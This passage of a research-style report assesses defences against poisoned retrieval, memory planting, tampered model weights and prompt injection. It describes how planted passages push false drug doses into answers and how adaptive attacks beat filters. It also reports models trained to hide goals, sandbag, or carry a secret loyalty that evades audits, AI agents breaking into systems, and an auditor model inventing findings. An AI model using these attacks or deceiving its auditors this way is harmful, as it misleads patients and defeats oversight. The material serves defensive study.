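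An attacker can use this similarity to push correct text out of the prompt. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, so the passage closely matches that question. If the system retrieves five passages and the attacker wrote all five, the model reads no document with the correct answer. The correct dose may still be in its weights, but the prompt contains the false dose five times and normally includes an instruction to answer from the documents.

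Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of planted false passages on Llama-3 8B, using 100 HotpotQA questions, which often require facts from more than one document. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers contained the attacker's false answer. With five, 96 did. Some of those answers mentioned the falsehood only to question it. In the one-passage test, a second model judged that 35 answers endorsed the falsehood and rated another 9 as unclear.

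A planted passage can lead a model to a false answer without stating it. Suppose a genuine leaflet allows eight tablets a day, and a planted page states that each tablet contains 1,000 mg instead of the true 500 mg. A model that reads both may calculate a daily maximum of 8,000 mg. Dahal and Xiong built a test for attacks of this type, in which the false answer appears only when the model combines a planted passage with a genuine one. A filter that searched for the false dose would not find it in either document.

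### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a provable guarantee. RobustRAG runs the question through the model separately for each retrieved document, so a false document can affect only the answer based on it. It then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it picks the most common one.

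Suppose a system retrieves ten documents about the maximum dose of acetaminophen, and an attacker wrote two of them. The correct answer is certain to win if it leads every other answer by more than two votes among the other eight documents, because the attacker's documents can add at most two votes to a wrong answer, whatever they contain. In the table, documents that don't mention a dose cast no vote, and some cautious leaflets give 3,000 mg.

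| Answers from the eight sound documents | Lead of 4,000 mg | The attacker's best result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six give 4,000 mg, one gives 3,000 mg, one gives no dose | 5 | Loses 6 to 3 | Yes |
| Three give 4,000 mg, five give no dose | 3 | Loses 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Four give 4,000 mg, two give 3,000 mg, two give no dose | 2 | Ties 4 to 4 | No |
| Two give 4,000 mg, six give no dose | 2 | Ties 2 to 2 | No |

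When four sound documents give 4,000 mg and two give 3,000 mg, an attacker with two planted pages does best to repeat the lower figure. Two pages giving 8,000 mg would lose the vote 4 to 2, but two more giving 3,000 mg would tie it at 4 to 4. When only two sound documents mention a dose, two planted pages are enough to break the guarantee, even though eight of the ten documents are sound. The sound documents that answer the question have to outnumber the false ones, and a patient who asks about a rare drug may get very few sound documents that answer it.

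The system can also read documents in groups, which gives the model more context for each answer but increases the damage one planted page can do. If ten documents are split into five pairs, two planted pages can spoil two pairs, and the other three can still win the vote. If they are split into groups of three, with the leftover document as its own group, there are only four groups, and two planted pages can spoil half of them.

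Free-text answers are harder to count as votes because different wordings, such as "4,000 mg" and "no more than four grams", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the documents. In the settings for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least three answers or in at least 20% of the answers that contained information, whichever is fewer.

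If all ten documents yield an answer, the threshold is two, so two planted pages can get "8,000 mg" onto the list. Xiang and colleagues used these settings mainly against a single planted page. A threshold of four would keep the false dose out, but it would also discard a correct dose that only three documents stated.

In tests on two models with 7 billion weights, the defence could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one document in ten was planted. When five in ten were planted, it could guarantee none. Real attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, down from between 37% and 100% without the defence. Accuracy on clean documents barely changed for most question-answering tests, but responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

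The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. But calculating it requires the correct answer and a clean set of documents, so it describes performance on test questions. A hospital couldn't use it to certify answers to new questions from patients.

### How many false documents can a system tolerate?

Later methods also depend on a majority, though they count it differently. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible set of a fixed number of retrieved documents and searches for the region of vector space where most of these sets lie. More than half of the sets must be free of planted documents. If two of ten documents are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain neither of them, so the condition holds. It fails with sets of three, because only 56 of the 120 are free of planted documents.

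On one collection where 20% of the retrieved texts were false, the method had 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%. The method guarantees a limit on how far planted pages can move the vector that represents the combined documents. This does not ensure that the answer is correct, because two leaflets that differ only in the dose can have nearly identical vectors.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a second model to find contradictions between documents, then keeps the largest set in which no two documents contradict each other. If the contradiction checks are perfect and fewer than half the documents are false, this set contains exactly the clean documents. Real checks make mistakes, and when Kumar and Sahaym ran a filter of this type on four collections, it rejected 42% of the clean documents.

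Retrieving more documents makes it harder for a fixed number of planted pages to determine the model's answer. In tests of *RAGSentinel* (2026), another method that relies on most of the retrieved documents being accurate, retrieving 16 documents instead of 8 cut the attack success rate from 5% to 1%. With five false documents, however, its accuracy on one set of questions fell to 31%.

The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes such certificates as holding under "a bounded poisoning budget", meaning a cap on how many passages the attacker controls. None of these methods enforces the cap. Xiang and colleagues argue that the cap is realistic for web search, because an attacker would have trouble getting many pages into the top results. That seems right for acetaminophen, which thousands of established sites cover, but it is much less convincing for a new rumour or a little-known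 product, where an attacker might write most of the existing pages.

### When a defence introduces new errors

Most tests count how many attacks a defence blocks, which misses false answers that the defence causes. Dahal and Xiong therefore ran each question four times, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, their adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword method removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others, so the number of responses with that answer didn't change.

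The TrustRAG defence filters the documents and settles conflicts partly by using the model's own knowledge. It seemed to do no better, removing 20 false answers and introducing 20. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of responses. In 16 of the 20 removals, the defence had stopped the model from endorsing the falsehood. Only 6 of the 20 introductions were real. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. By the judge model's count, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11.

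The difference between the two defences grew when the attacker planted five passages. On the questions where the judge reached a verdict for both, 71% of responses endorsed the false answer under the keyword method and 10% under TrustRAG. Voting can't help once the sound documents are no longer the majority, but a model that learned the right answer in training may still give it.

Protection in use therefore depends partly on the weights being intact. Tan and colleagues object that defences such as TrustRAG do poorly when the model knows little about the subject. Such defences would do even worse if the relevant fact had been altered in the model, because the model's own knowledge could then support the planted page.

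Some simpler protections fail badly. When Dahal and Xiong instructed the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, its endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on another set of questions. A detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 cases with one planted passage but none with five, because false passages no longer look unusual when they make up most of what is retrieved.

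Published results may also overstate how well filters work, because many come from tests on passages that are easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations and found that at least 8 used planted passages containing the exact target question, which is how PoisonedRAG's code writes them. When they deleted only the question, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

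Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold the defence would use in practice. Combining defences seems to help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which combinations did better than single defences but still left some risk.

### An agent that scores retrieved text

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, describe an "evaluation agent", a program that checks the retrieved documents and the model's answer and calculates a trust score:

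$$T = 0.4\,F + 0.35\,C + 0.25\,(1-P).$$

$F$ measures how strongly the documents support the answer, $C$ measures how well the documents agree with each other, and $P$ is the estimated probability that someone has tampered with the documents. All three range from 0 to 1. The estimate of $P$ is based on signs such as phrases that override instructions, odd formatting, and contradictions within a document. A score below 0.5 counts as a warning, and the agent lowers the score further when $P$ exceeds 0.7.

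A planted dose can score high on this formula. If the model copies 8,000 mg from a false leaflet, the leaflet supports the answer and $F$ is high. Suppose $F$ and $C$ are both 0.9. In the tests, $P$ averaged about 0.32 for documents in which only a name or number had changed, which gives $T = 0.36+0.315+0.17 = 0.845$, well above the warning level.

Giri and colleagues tested the agent on 50 questions, first with clean documents and then with 30% of the documents altered. Each run had about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. The table shows the detection rates when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

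| Change to the document | Poisoned samples detected |
|---|---|
| Added instruction to override the answer | 100% |
| Added statement that contradicts the original | 53% |
| Misleading qualifier or hedge | 20% |
| Name or number replaced in place | 0% |
| Mixture of all four | 40% |

With only 15 samples, the true detection rate for replaced names and numbers could still be as high as 20%. On the mixture, the agent raised no false alarms and classified 91% of samples correctly, but labeling every sample clean would have scored 85%. With Qwen 3.5 35B, the agent scored below 85% because the model's wordier, more hedged answers lowered $F$ and led the agent to flag more than 20 of the 85 clean samples.

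Giri and colleagues state that no change of threshold or weights would recover the missed cases, because a replaced number leaves no trace in the surrounding text. Detecting the change requires outside knowledge, such as a fact base like those used to screen a model's answers. Their test of the agent on 40 rules for writing secure software was a partial exception. The agent detected 58% of the replaced values, probably because they conflicted with other rules in the collection, but none of the contradictions or misleading qualifiers.

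The agent takes about 17 seconds per query on an ordinary processor, so its designers recommend it for reviewing documents in batches. They expect a graphics processor to cut the checking time to under 2 seconds. The tests measured whether the agent noticed altered documents, but not how often the model repeated the false claims.

### Do injection defences help frontier models resist false claims?

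Developers of the most capable models have put a lot of work into a related problem, prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions while the model learns to resist them and still complete the user's task. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

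The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18 times lower, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 18 attempts at 3.77%. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the deployed system to help block harmful requests. Its published jailbreak tests measure the model without those classifiers.

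The success rate of injection attacks can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. On a system that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

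These figures are weak evidence of how well a model resists false claims, because a model that followed its injection training perfectly could ignore a hidden command in a leaflet and still report the leaflet's false dose.

The early RobustRAG experiments show that a model's score against injected instructions doesn't predict its score against false passages. Xiang and colleagues tried both attacks on two old, undefended models, using two sets of short questions. On one set, injection succeeded 85% and 93% of the time, and false passages only 37% and 38%. On the other set, false passages succeeded more often than injection against one of the models, by 80% to 66%.

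The defences overlap when a planted page contains instructions on what to answer or presents its falsehood as an order to correct earlier information, so injection training may well help there. It is likely to help less against an ordinary statement that the latest data support a higher dose. Some attacks in the survey by Kumar and Sahaym are worded in a similar way.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers false premises under honesty, and prompt injection under agentic safety. A false premise is an untrue assumption in the user's question, such as "Why is 8,000 mg the safe maximum?" It resembles a false document more than an injected command does, but the user gives no evidence for the claim. A harder test would give the model a convincing leaflet with a false dose and a plausible publisher, and measure how often the model repeated the dose. The 2026 experiments by Dahal and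 Xiong and by Giri and colleagues used open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over false text in real use concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots had repeated the claims 33% of the time. It argued that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence AI systems, a tactic others have called "LLM grooming".

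Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps, known as data voids, explained the references better than successful grooming did.

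Part of the difference between 33% and 5% comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its figure describes what happens when someone asks about a planted falsehood, so it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see one. The journal's study was small, and its lower figure also depends on the subjects the researchers chose.

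The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because planted pages are likely to outnumber sound ones in a data void. If seven of ten retrieved pages come from one network, a majority vote will favour the network's claims, whether or not its owners meant to influence chatbots. Counting all its sites as a single source would help, but only if someone had already identified them as connected.

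Neither audit separated what the models had learned in training from what they retrieved when asked. A link to a Pravda page suggests retrieval, in which case blocking the network's sites in search would remove the source immediately. Blocking them would not remove a claim already in the model's weights. The audits also did not test whether readers believed what the chatbots wrote, so the harm to users remains unmeasured.

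### Text planted in an assistant's memory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft's researchers found in email traffic are better evidence of intent, because they contained instructions to store promotional text in an assistant's memory. To detect the planted text only by questioning the assistants, an auditor would have had to use the account of someone who had clicked a button and ask about the right company. Microsoft's findings don't show whether anyone made a worse decision because of the planted text.

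Injection training teaches a model to distrust commands in third-party content, but it may not stop this technique, because a click on one of these buttons can send the command as if the user had typed it. Once the assistant has stored the note, voting across documents won't help either, because the note enters later prompts separately from the retrieved pages.

An assistant could show the user each new note and ask for confirmation before saving it. It could also record each note's source, so that "this company is a trusted source" would later be labeled as text from the company's own button. Both measures depend on people reading what they approve, and someone who clicked "Summarize with AI" to save time may approve the note without reading it.

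## What evidence would show that a protection works in real deployments?

Most published scores for these protections come from experiments on small open models. The researchers usually test known attacks, mix manipulated and clean cases in similar numbers, and assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. In a real deployment, manipulation is probably rare, and the attacker may have read the paper that describes the defence.

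### Why a laboratory score may not carry over

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 47.2% of the papers extended their conclusions to untested models without enough evidence, and 73.6% described the model too vaguely for anyone else to identify the exact version.

A protection's performance can depend heavily on the version of the underlying model. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose original description named only "GPT-4". It caught 82% of the hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. A hospital that tested a screen in spring could therefore be running a much weaker one by autumn if the model's supplier had updated it.

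Compression can have a similar effect. Evertz and colleagues measured how often attackers could extract a secret from CodeLlama 7B, a Meta model for writing code. In one distributor's copies, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the full model and 58% to 70% of the time on quantized (compressed) versions. Another distributor's copies mostly showed no such increase. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about a compressed copy that someone else prepared.

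### Ten tampered models among 100,000

Suppose a model hub hosts 100,000 models, and someone has tampered with 10 of them. The hub scans every model with a test that detects 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, the test flags 9.5 of the tampered models and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models have been tampered with.

If $\pi$ is the share of models that are tampered with, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

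$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Better detection hardly helps here. A test that caught all 10 tampered models would still be right in only about 1% of its alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

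How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer can investigate a model in an hour, 110 alarms are about three weeks' work, and a rate of 0.1% may be good enough. If the hub removes flagged models automatically, about half the removals would affect innocent uploaders even at a rate of 0.01%.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring such base rates as a common pitfall in its field. The mistake is easy to make because the problem doesn't show up in a balanced test set. If half the models in a test are tampered with, about 99% of the alarms are correct at the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate.

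The hub could also run a second test on every flagged model. If that test had the same two rates as the first and made its errors independently, about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But two tests that both rely on unusually confident answers will tend to flag the same clean models, so the second test could remove far fewer false alarms.

A language model asked to review the alarms may invent findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted absurd errors in documents and asked a model to find them. When the model had more documents than it could process, it reported plausible-sounding errors that nobody had planted.

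### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose researchers plant 300 manipulations and a test catches all of them. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is

$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Because the test missed none of the 300 cases, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no more than about 1%. If it had missed one, the limit would be about 1.6%.

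This holds only if the cases are independent. Thirty rephrased questions about each of 10 altered facts also make 300 cases, but if the test gives the same result for every question about a fact, they count as only 10. With 10 cases and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

The limit also applies only to manipulations like the ones planted. For example, researchers who tested the tracing method by Youssef and colleagues only on rank-one edits could see 300 successes and not learn that it almost always fails on AlphaEdit edits. If the researchers split the 300 cases evenly among six manipulation methods and still saw no misses, the limit for each method would be about 6%.

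The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show that a test's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The hub in the example needs a rate that low for even half its alarms to be right. Fang and colleagues had 16 clean controls in their main experiment and 30 in their test of different deployment settings. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for every backdoor configuration, but that still gives hundreds of clean models at most. A hub could try its test on models it already hosts, though it can't be sure that all of them are clean.

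This is much easier for a test that judges single facts, such as an edit classifier, because one clean model can supply tens of thousands of unedited facts. The result would hold for that model but might not apply to others.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A detector's 1% miss rate on test cases applies to a real attack only if the attacker's manipulation is effectively a random draw from those cases. Someone who alters a downloaded model can run a published detector on it in private and keep trying new alterations until one passes, then upload that version. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average.

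An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the defence and tries to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

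One of the defences trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Against it, 2% of a fixed set of known attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Four others are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best let through 71%. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a selection of these scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, compared with 100% for the participants collectively.

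These attackers had advantages that real attackers might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A company can hide that score and block accounts that keep probing. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

None of the 12 defences was meant to find altered facts, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to edit detectors or fact bases. But the designers of those defences tested them against fixed lists of attacks, and the designers of most protections for factual knowledge made the same mistake. Until someone tries hard to get an altered fact past an edit detector, the detector's published score is best read as an upper limit on how well it works against a capable attacker.

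A defender can keep part of a test secret, such as the list of drug doses it checks. This makes an attacker's private practice runs less useful, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding the test's weaknesses. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that layered and partly secret defences have protected users, but argue that the secrecy prevents rigorous evaluation.

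They argue more broadly that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and measure than the attacks researchers studied a decade ago. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label after a small, precisely limited change to the image. There is no comparable limit on what someone can write in a prompt, and no formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and an attack can fool that model too.

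Two of their points apply directly to altered facts. A proper experiment on poisoned pretraining data needs a clean model, trained in the same way, to compare with the poisoned one, and a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test on the same system a year later.

Altered facts are easier to study in one respect, because a model either gives 4,000 mg as the maximum dose or it doesn't. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrow, formally defined problems. One such problem would be to detect any change to a specified list of 20,000 facts when the attacker changes one fact by altering at most one matrix. Solving it wouldn't cover every attack, but researchers could at least agree on whether it had been solved.

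### Blind tests

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran an influential one in March 2025. *Did you lie?* (2026) identifies the model as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its trainers had given it a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. The model refused to admit this when asked.

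Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the weights and training data led to a successful audit, while the team that could only query the model failed.

The game shows that such an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to give a useful estimate of how often. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no clean model that a team could wrongly flag.

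The UK AI Security Institute and its partners added honest models in a later auditing game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were honest. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

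After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors finished with two of the five classified correctly. Taylor and colleagues state that five models are too few to support any quantitative guarantee.

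*AuditBench* gets a larger sample by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. It has 56 models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The agent questions a model, then submits 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

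The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second model write many document openings, which the audited model continues as plain text. Tools for reading the model's internals helped less. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, partly because noisy results sent it after false leads.

The best tool worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with success rates above 80%. Data poisoning also teaches a model through documents, so the tool may be worth trying on planted facts. A false drug dose would probably be harder to find than flattery, though, because it would appear only in answers about that drug, while flattery can appear in almost any conversation. *AuditBench* also has no clean models, so its success rates don't account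 for false accusations.

How much auditors know in advance can matter more than their tools. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion weights to promote one politician's interests under narrow conditions, then tried five methods of questioning them. No method revealed anything until the questions named the politician, and even then the best method did so in only 17% of answers.

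Checking the training data worked better. A second model rated samples of the data for suspicious content and identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes than when the share was higher. But those examples encouraged political violence and similar acts, so they stood out from ordinary conversations in a way that a sentence with a wrong dose would not.

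### A blind test for planted facts

Nobody appears to have run such a game for altered facts in a production-scale model. One could follow the sandbagging game closely:

1. A referee makes copies of a production model and keeps them away from customers.
2. A red team plants one false but harmless fact in some copies. It makes honest changes to others, such as correcting an outdated guideline, and leaves the rest alone.
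3. Several teams of auditors examine the copies without knowing how many are altered. Each team gets a different level of access, and some also get a trusted copy.
4. Before a deadline, each team states how likely it thinks it is that each copy contains a planted falsehood, which fact it suspects, and why.
5. The referee reveals the answers and counts the misses, the false alarms, and the honest corrections that a team mistook for attacks.

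The test needs to include copies with honest corrections. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect score by flagging every copy that differs from the original, which a hash comparison can do in a minute.

The referee should also vary what the auditors know. One team might be told only that something could be wrong, another that the false fact concerns medicine, and another the name of the drug. A false dose that needs no trigger should be easy to find once the auditors know the drug, unlike the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. The results would show how much a protection depends on guessing the attacker's target well.

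Such a test could include many weight edits. A rank-one edit takes minutes, and the referee can store it as two short lists of numbers, so 300 altered copies need little more space than one. Poisoning a model during pretraining takes a separate training run for each case, and a developer might afford only five. If the auditors found the falsehood in all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Developers could add cases by poisoning a short period of further training, but those results might not apply to pretraining.

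Only the developer of a closed model could supply the copies. The developer would also have a stake in the result, which is a good reason to let an outside referee choose the facts and publish the score.

### What an operator could measure

Even a good result in a blind test wouldn't show how well a protection works over months of use by busy people. The system's operator can measure that, and five measurements would be especially useful.

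The simplest evidence is the share of planted test cases that the system catches. A hospital could put a false leaflet into a separate copy of its document collection, ask about it from a test account, and see whether anyone gets a warning. It should repeat the test after every update, because Evertz and colleagues' results changed so much between versions of one model.

The longer a falsehood goes undetected, the more people it reaches. Suppose a hospital checks its model on 20,000 important facts once a week, and someone alters one of them, a drug dose, at a random moment. If the check works, it finds the change after 3.5 days on average. If 200 people a day ask about that drug's dose, the model will have given about 700 people the wrong answer by then. A daily check would cut this to about 100.

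The number of false alarms per week is a better measure of the burden on staff than a percentage. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a screen on a system that gives 200,000 answers a week would raise about 200 false alarms. At five minutes each, they would take a pharmacist nearly 17 hours.

Operators should also count the honest updates that a protection blocks or delays. If a new guideline lowers a maximum dose, a system that treats every changed dose as an attack will keep recommending the old one. A protection that blocks one dangerous falsehood a year and delays ten safety corrections could do more harm than good.

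A protection's effect on decisions matters most and is the hardest to measure. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments showed that a model's decisions do not always match its answers. People may likewise ignore a warning or distrust a correct answer. A hospital could give staff simulated patients, show the warnings to a randomly chosen half of them, and compare how many wrong doses each group prescribes. The audits in the Pravda dispute did not measure effects on decisions.

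### Why silence proves little

A year without reported incidents is weak evidence that a protection works, because tampering can go undetected. Suppose 20 facts are altered across many deployed systems, and each alteration has an independent 5% chance of being recognised as tampering within a year. The chance that nobody reports any of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

The 5% is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect a low figure. Youssef and colleagues noted that users tend to dismiss a false answer as an ordinary AI mistake. A patient with liver damage may never connect the damage with an answer the model gave weeks before. Most operators don't look for altered facts, so they have nothing to report.

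A lack of detections is more informative when the operator knows how well its monitoring works. If a hospital catches 95% of its planted test cases within a week, a year without a real detection is fairly good evidence that nobody altered a fact in a similar way. It is only weak evidence about methods the planted cases didn't cover.

### What the law and outside auditors ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training.

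The article sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or testing method. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also makes it unclear how far the duty covers an employee who is allowed to edit the weights. The duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices but usually not a general chatbot that someone asks about acetaminophen. The high-risk duties don't apply yet; the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

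A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as narrow, centred on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A developer that found a false drug dose planted in its model before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report it under that definition.

It is unclear whether any developer's current commitment to outside audits covers factual integrity. Goyal and colleagues give discrimination, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of what audits can assess. An auditor hired to look for dangerous abilities has no particular reason to check whether the model gives correct drug doses.

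Auditors may also get too little access to find an altered fact. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

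Goyal and colleagues also used simulated audits to test how much access an auditor needs. In one of them, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor needed access to the model's internals to catch this reliably, and extra queries or computing power could not substitute for that access. The models were small classifiers, so the result may not hold for language models. But auditors looking for altered facts should worry about a similar deception, in which a company sends their questions to a clean copy of the model and everyone else's to the altered one.

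### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. It places the main protections by their results on altered or false facts, or on the closest problem researchers have tested.

| Evidence | What it takes | Where the protections stand |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test with known attacks | Detection and false-alarm rates on fixed cases | Edit detectors, methods that reverse edits, fact-base screens, training-data filters and most retrieval filters |
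| Attack by people who know the defence | Independent researchers with time, computing power and full details | Tamper-resistant training and many injection defences failed here. Voting across documents has a proof, which holds while the attacker controls few enough of them |
| Blind test on a production-scale model | Planted falsehoods, clean copies and honest changes, with an outside referee | No protection against altered facts. Auditing games have covered hidden goals and sandbagging, mostly on smaller models |
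| Trial on a live system | Planted cases, and counts of false alarms and blocked updates | None with planted false facts. Tests for swapped models, including the one by Fang and colleagues, have run on live services, where nobody could confirm most of the flags |
| Monitored deployment | Months of all five field measurements, repeated after each update | None. Signed hashes are routine for other software, but Han and colleagues found no extensive validation of hashing for deployed medical models |

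A signed hash needs less of this evidence than the other protections because it detects changed files using well-tested cryptography. A hospital would still need to test whether its staff check the signature before every update and refuse to install a file that fails the check.
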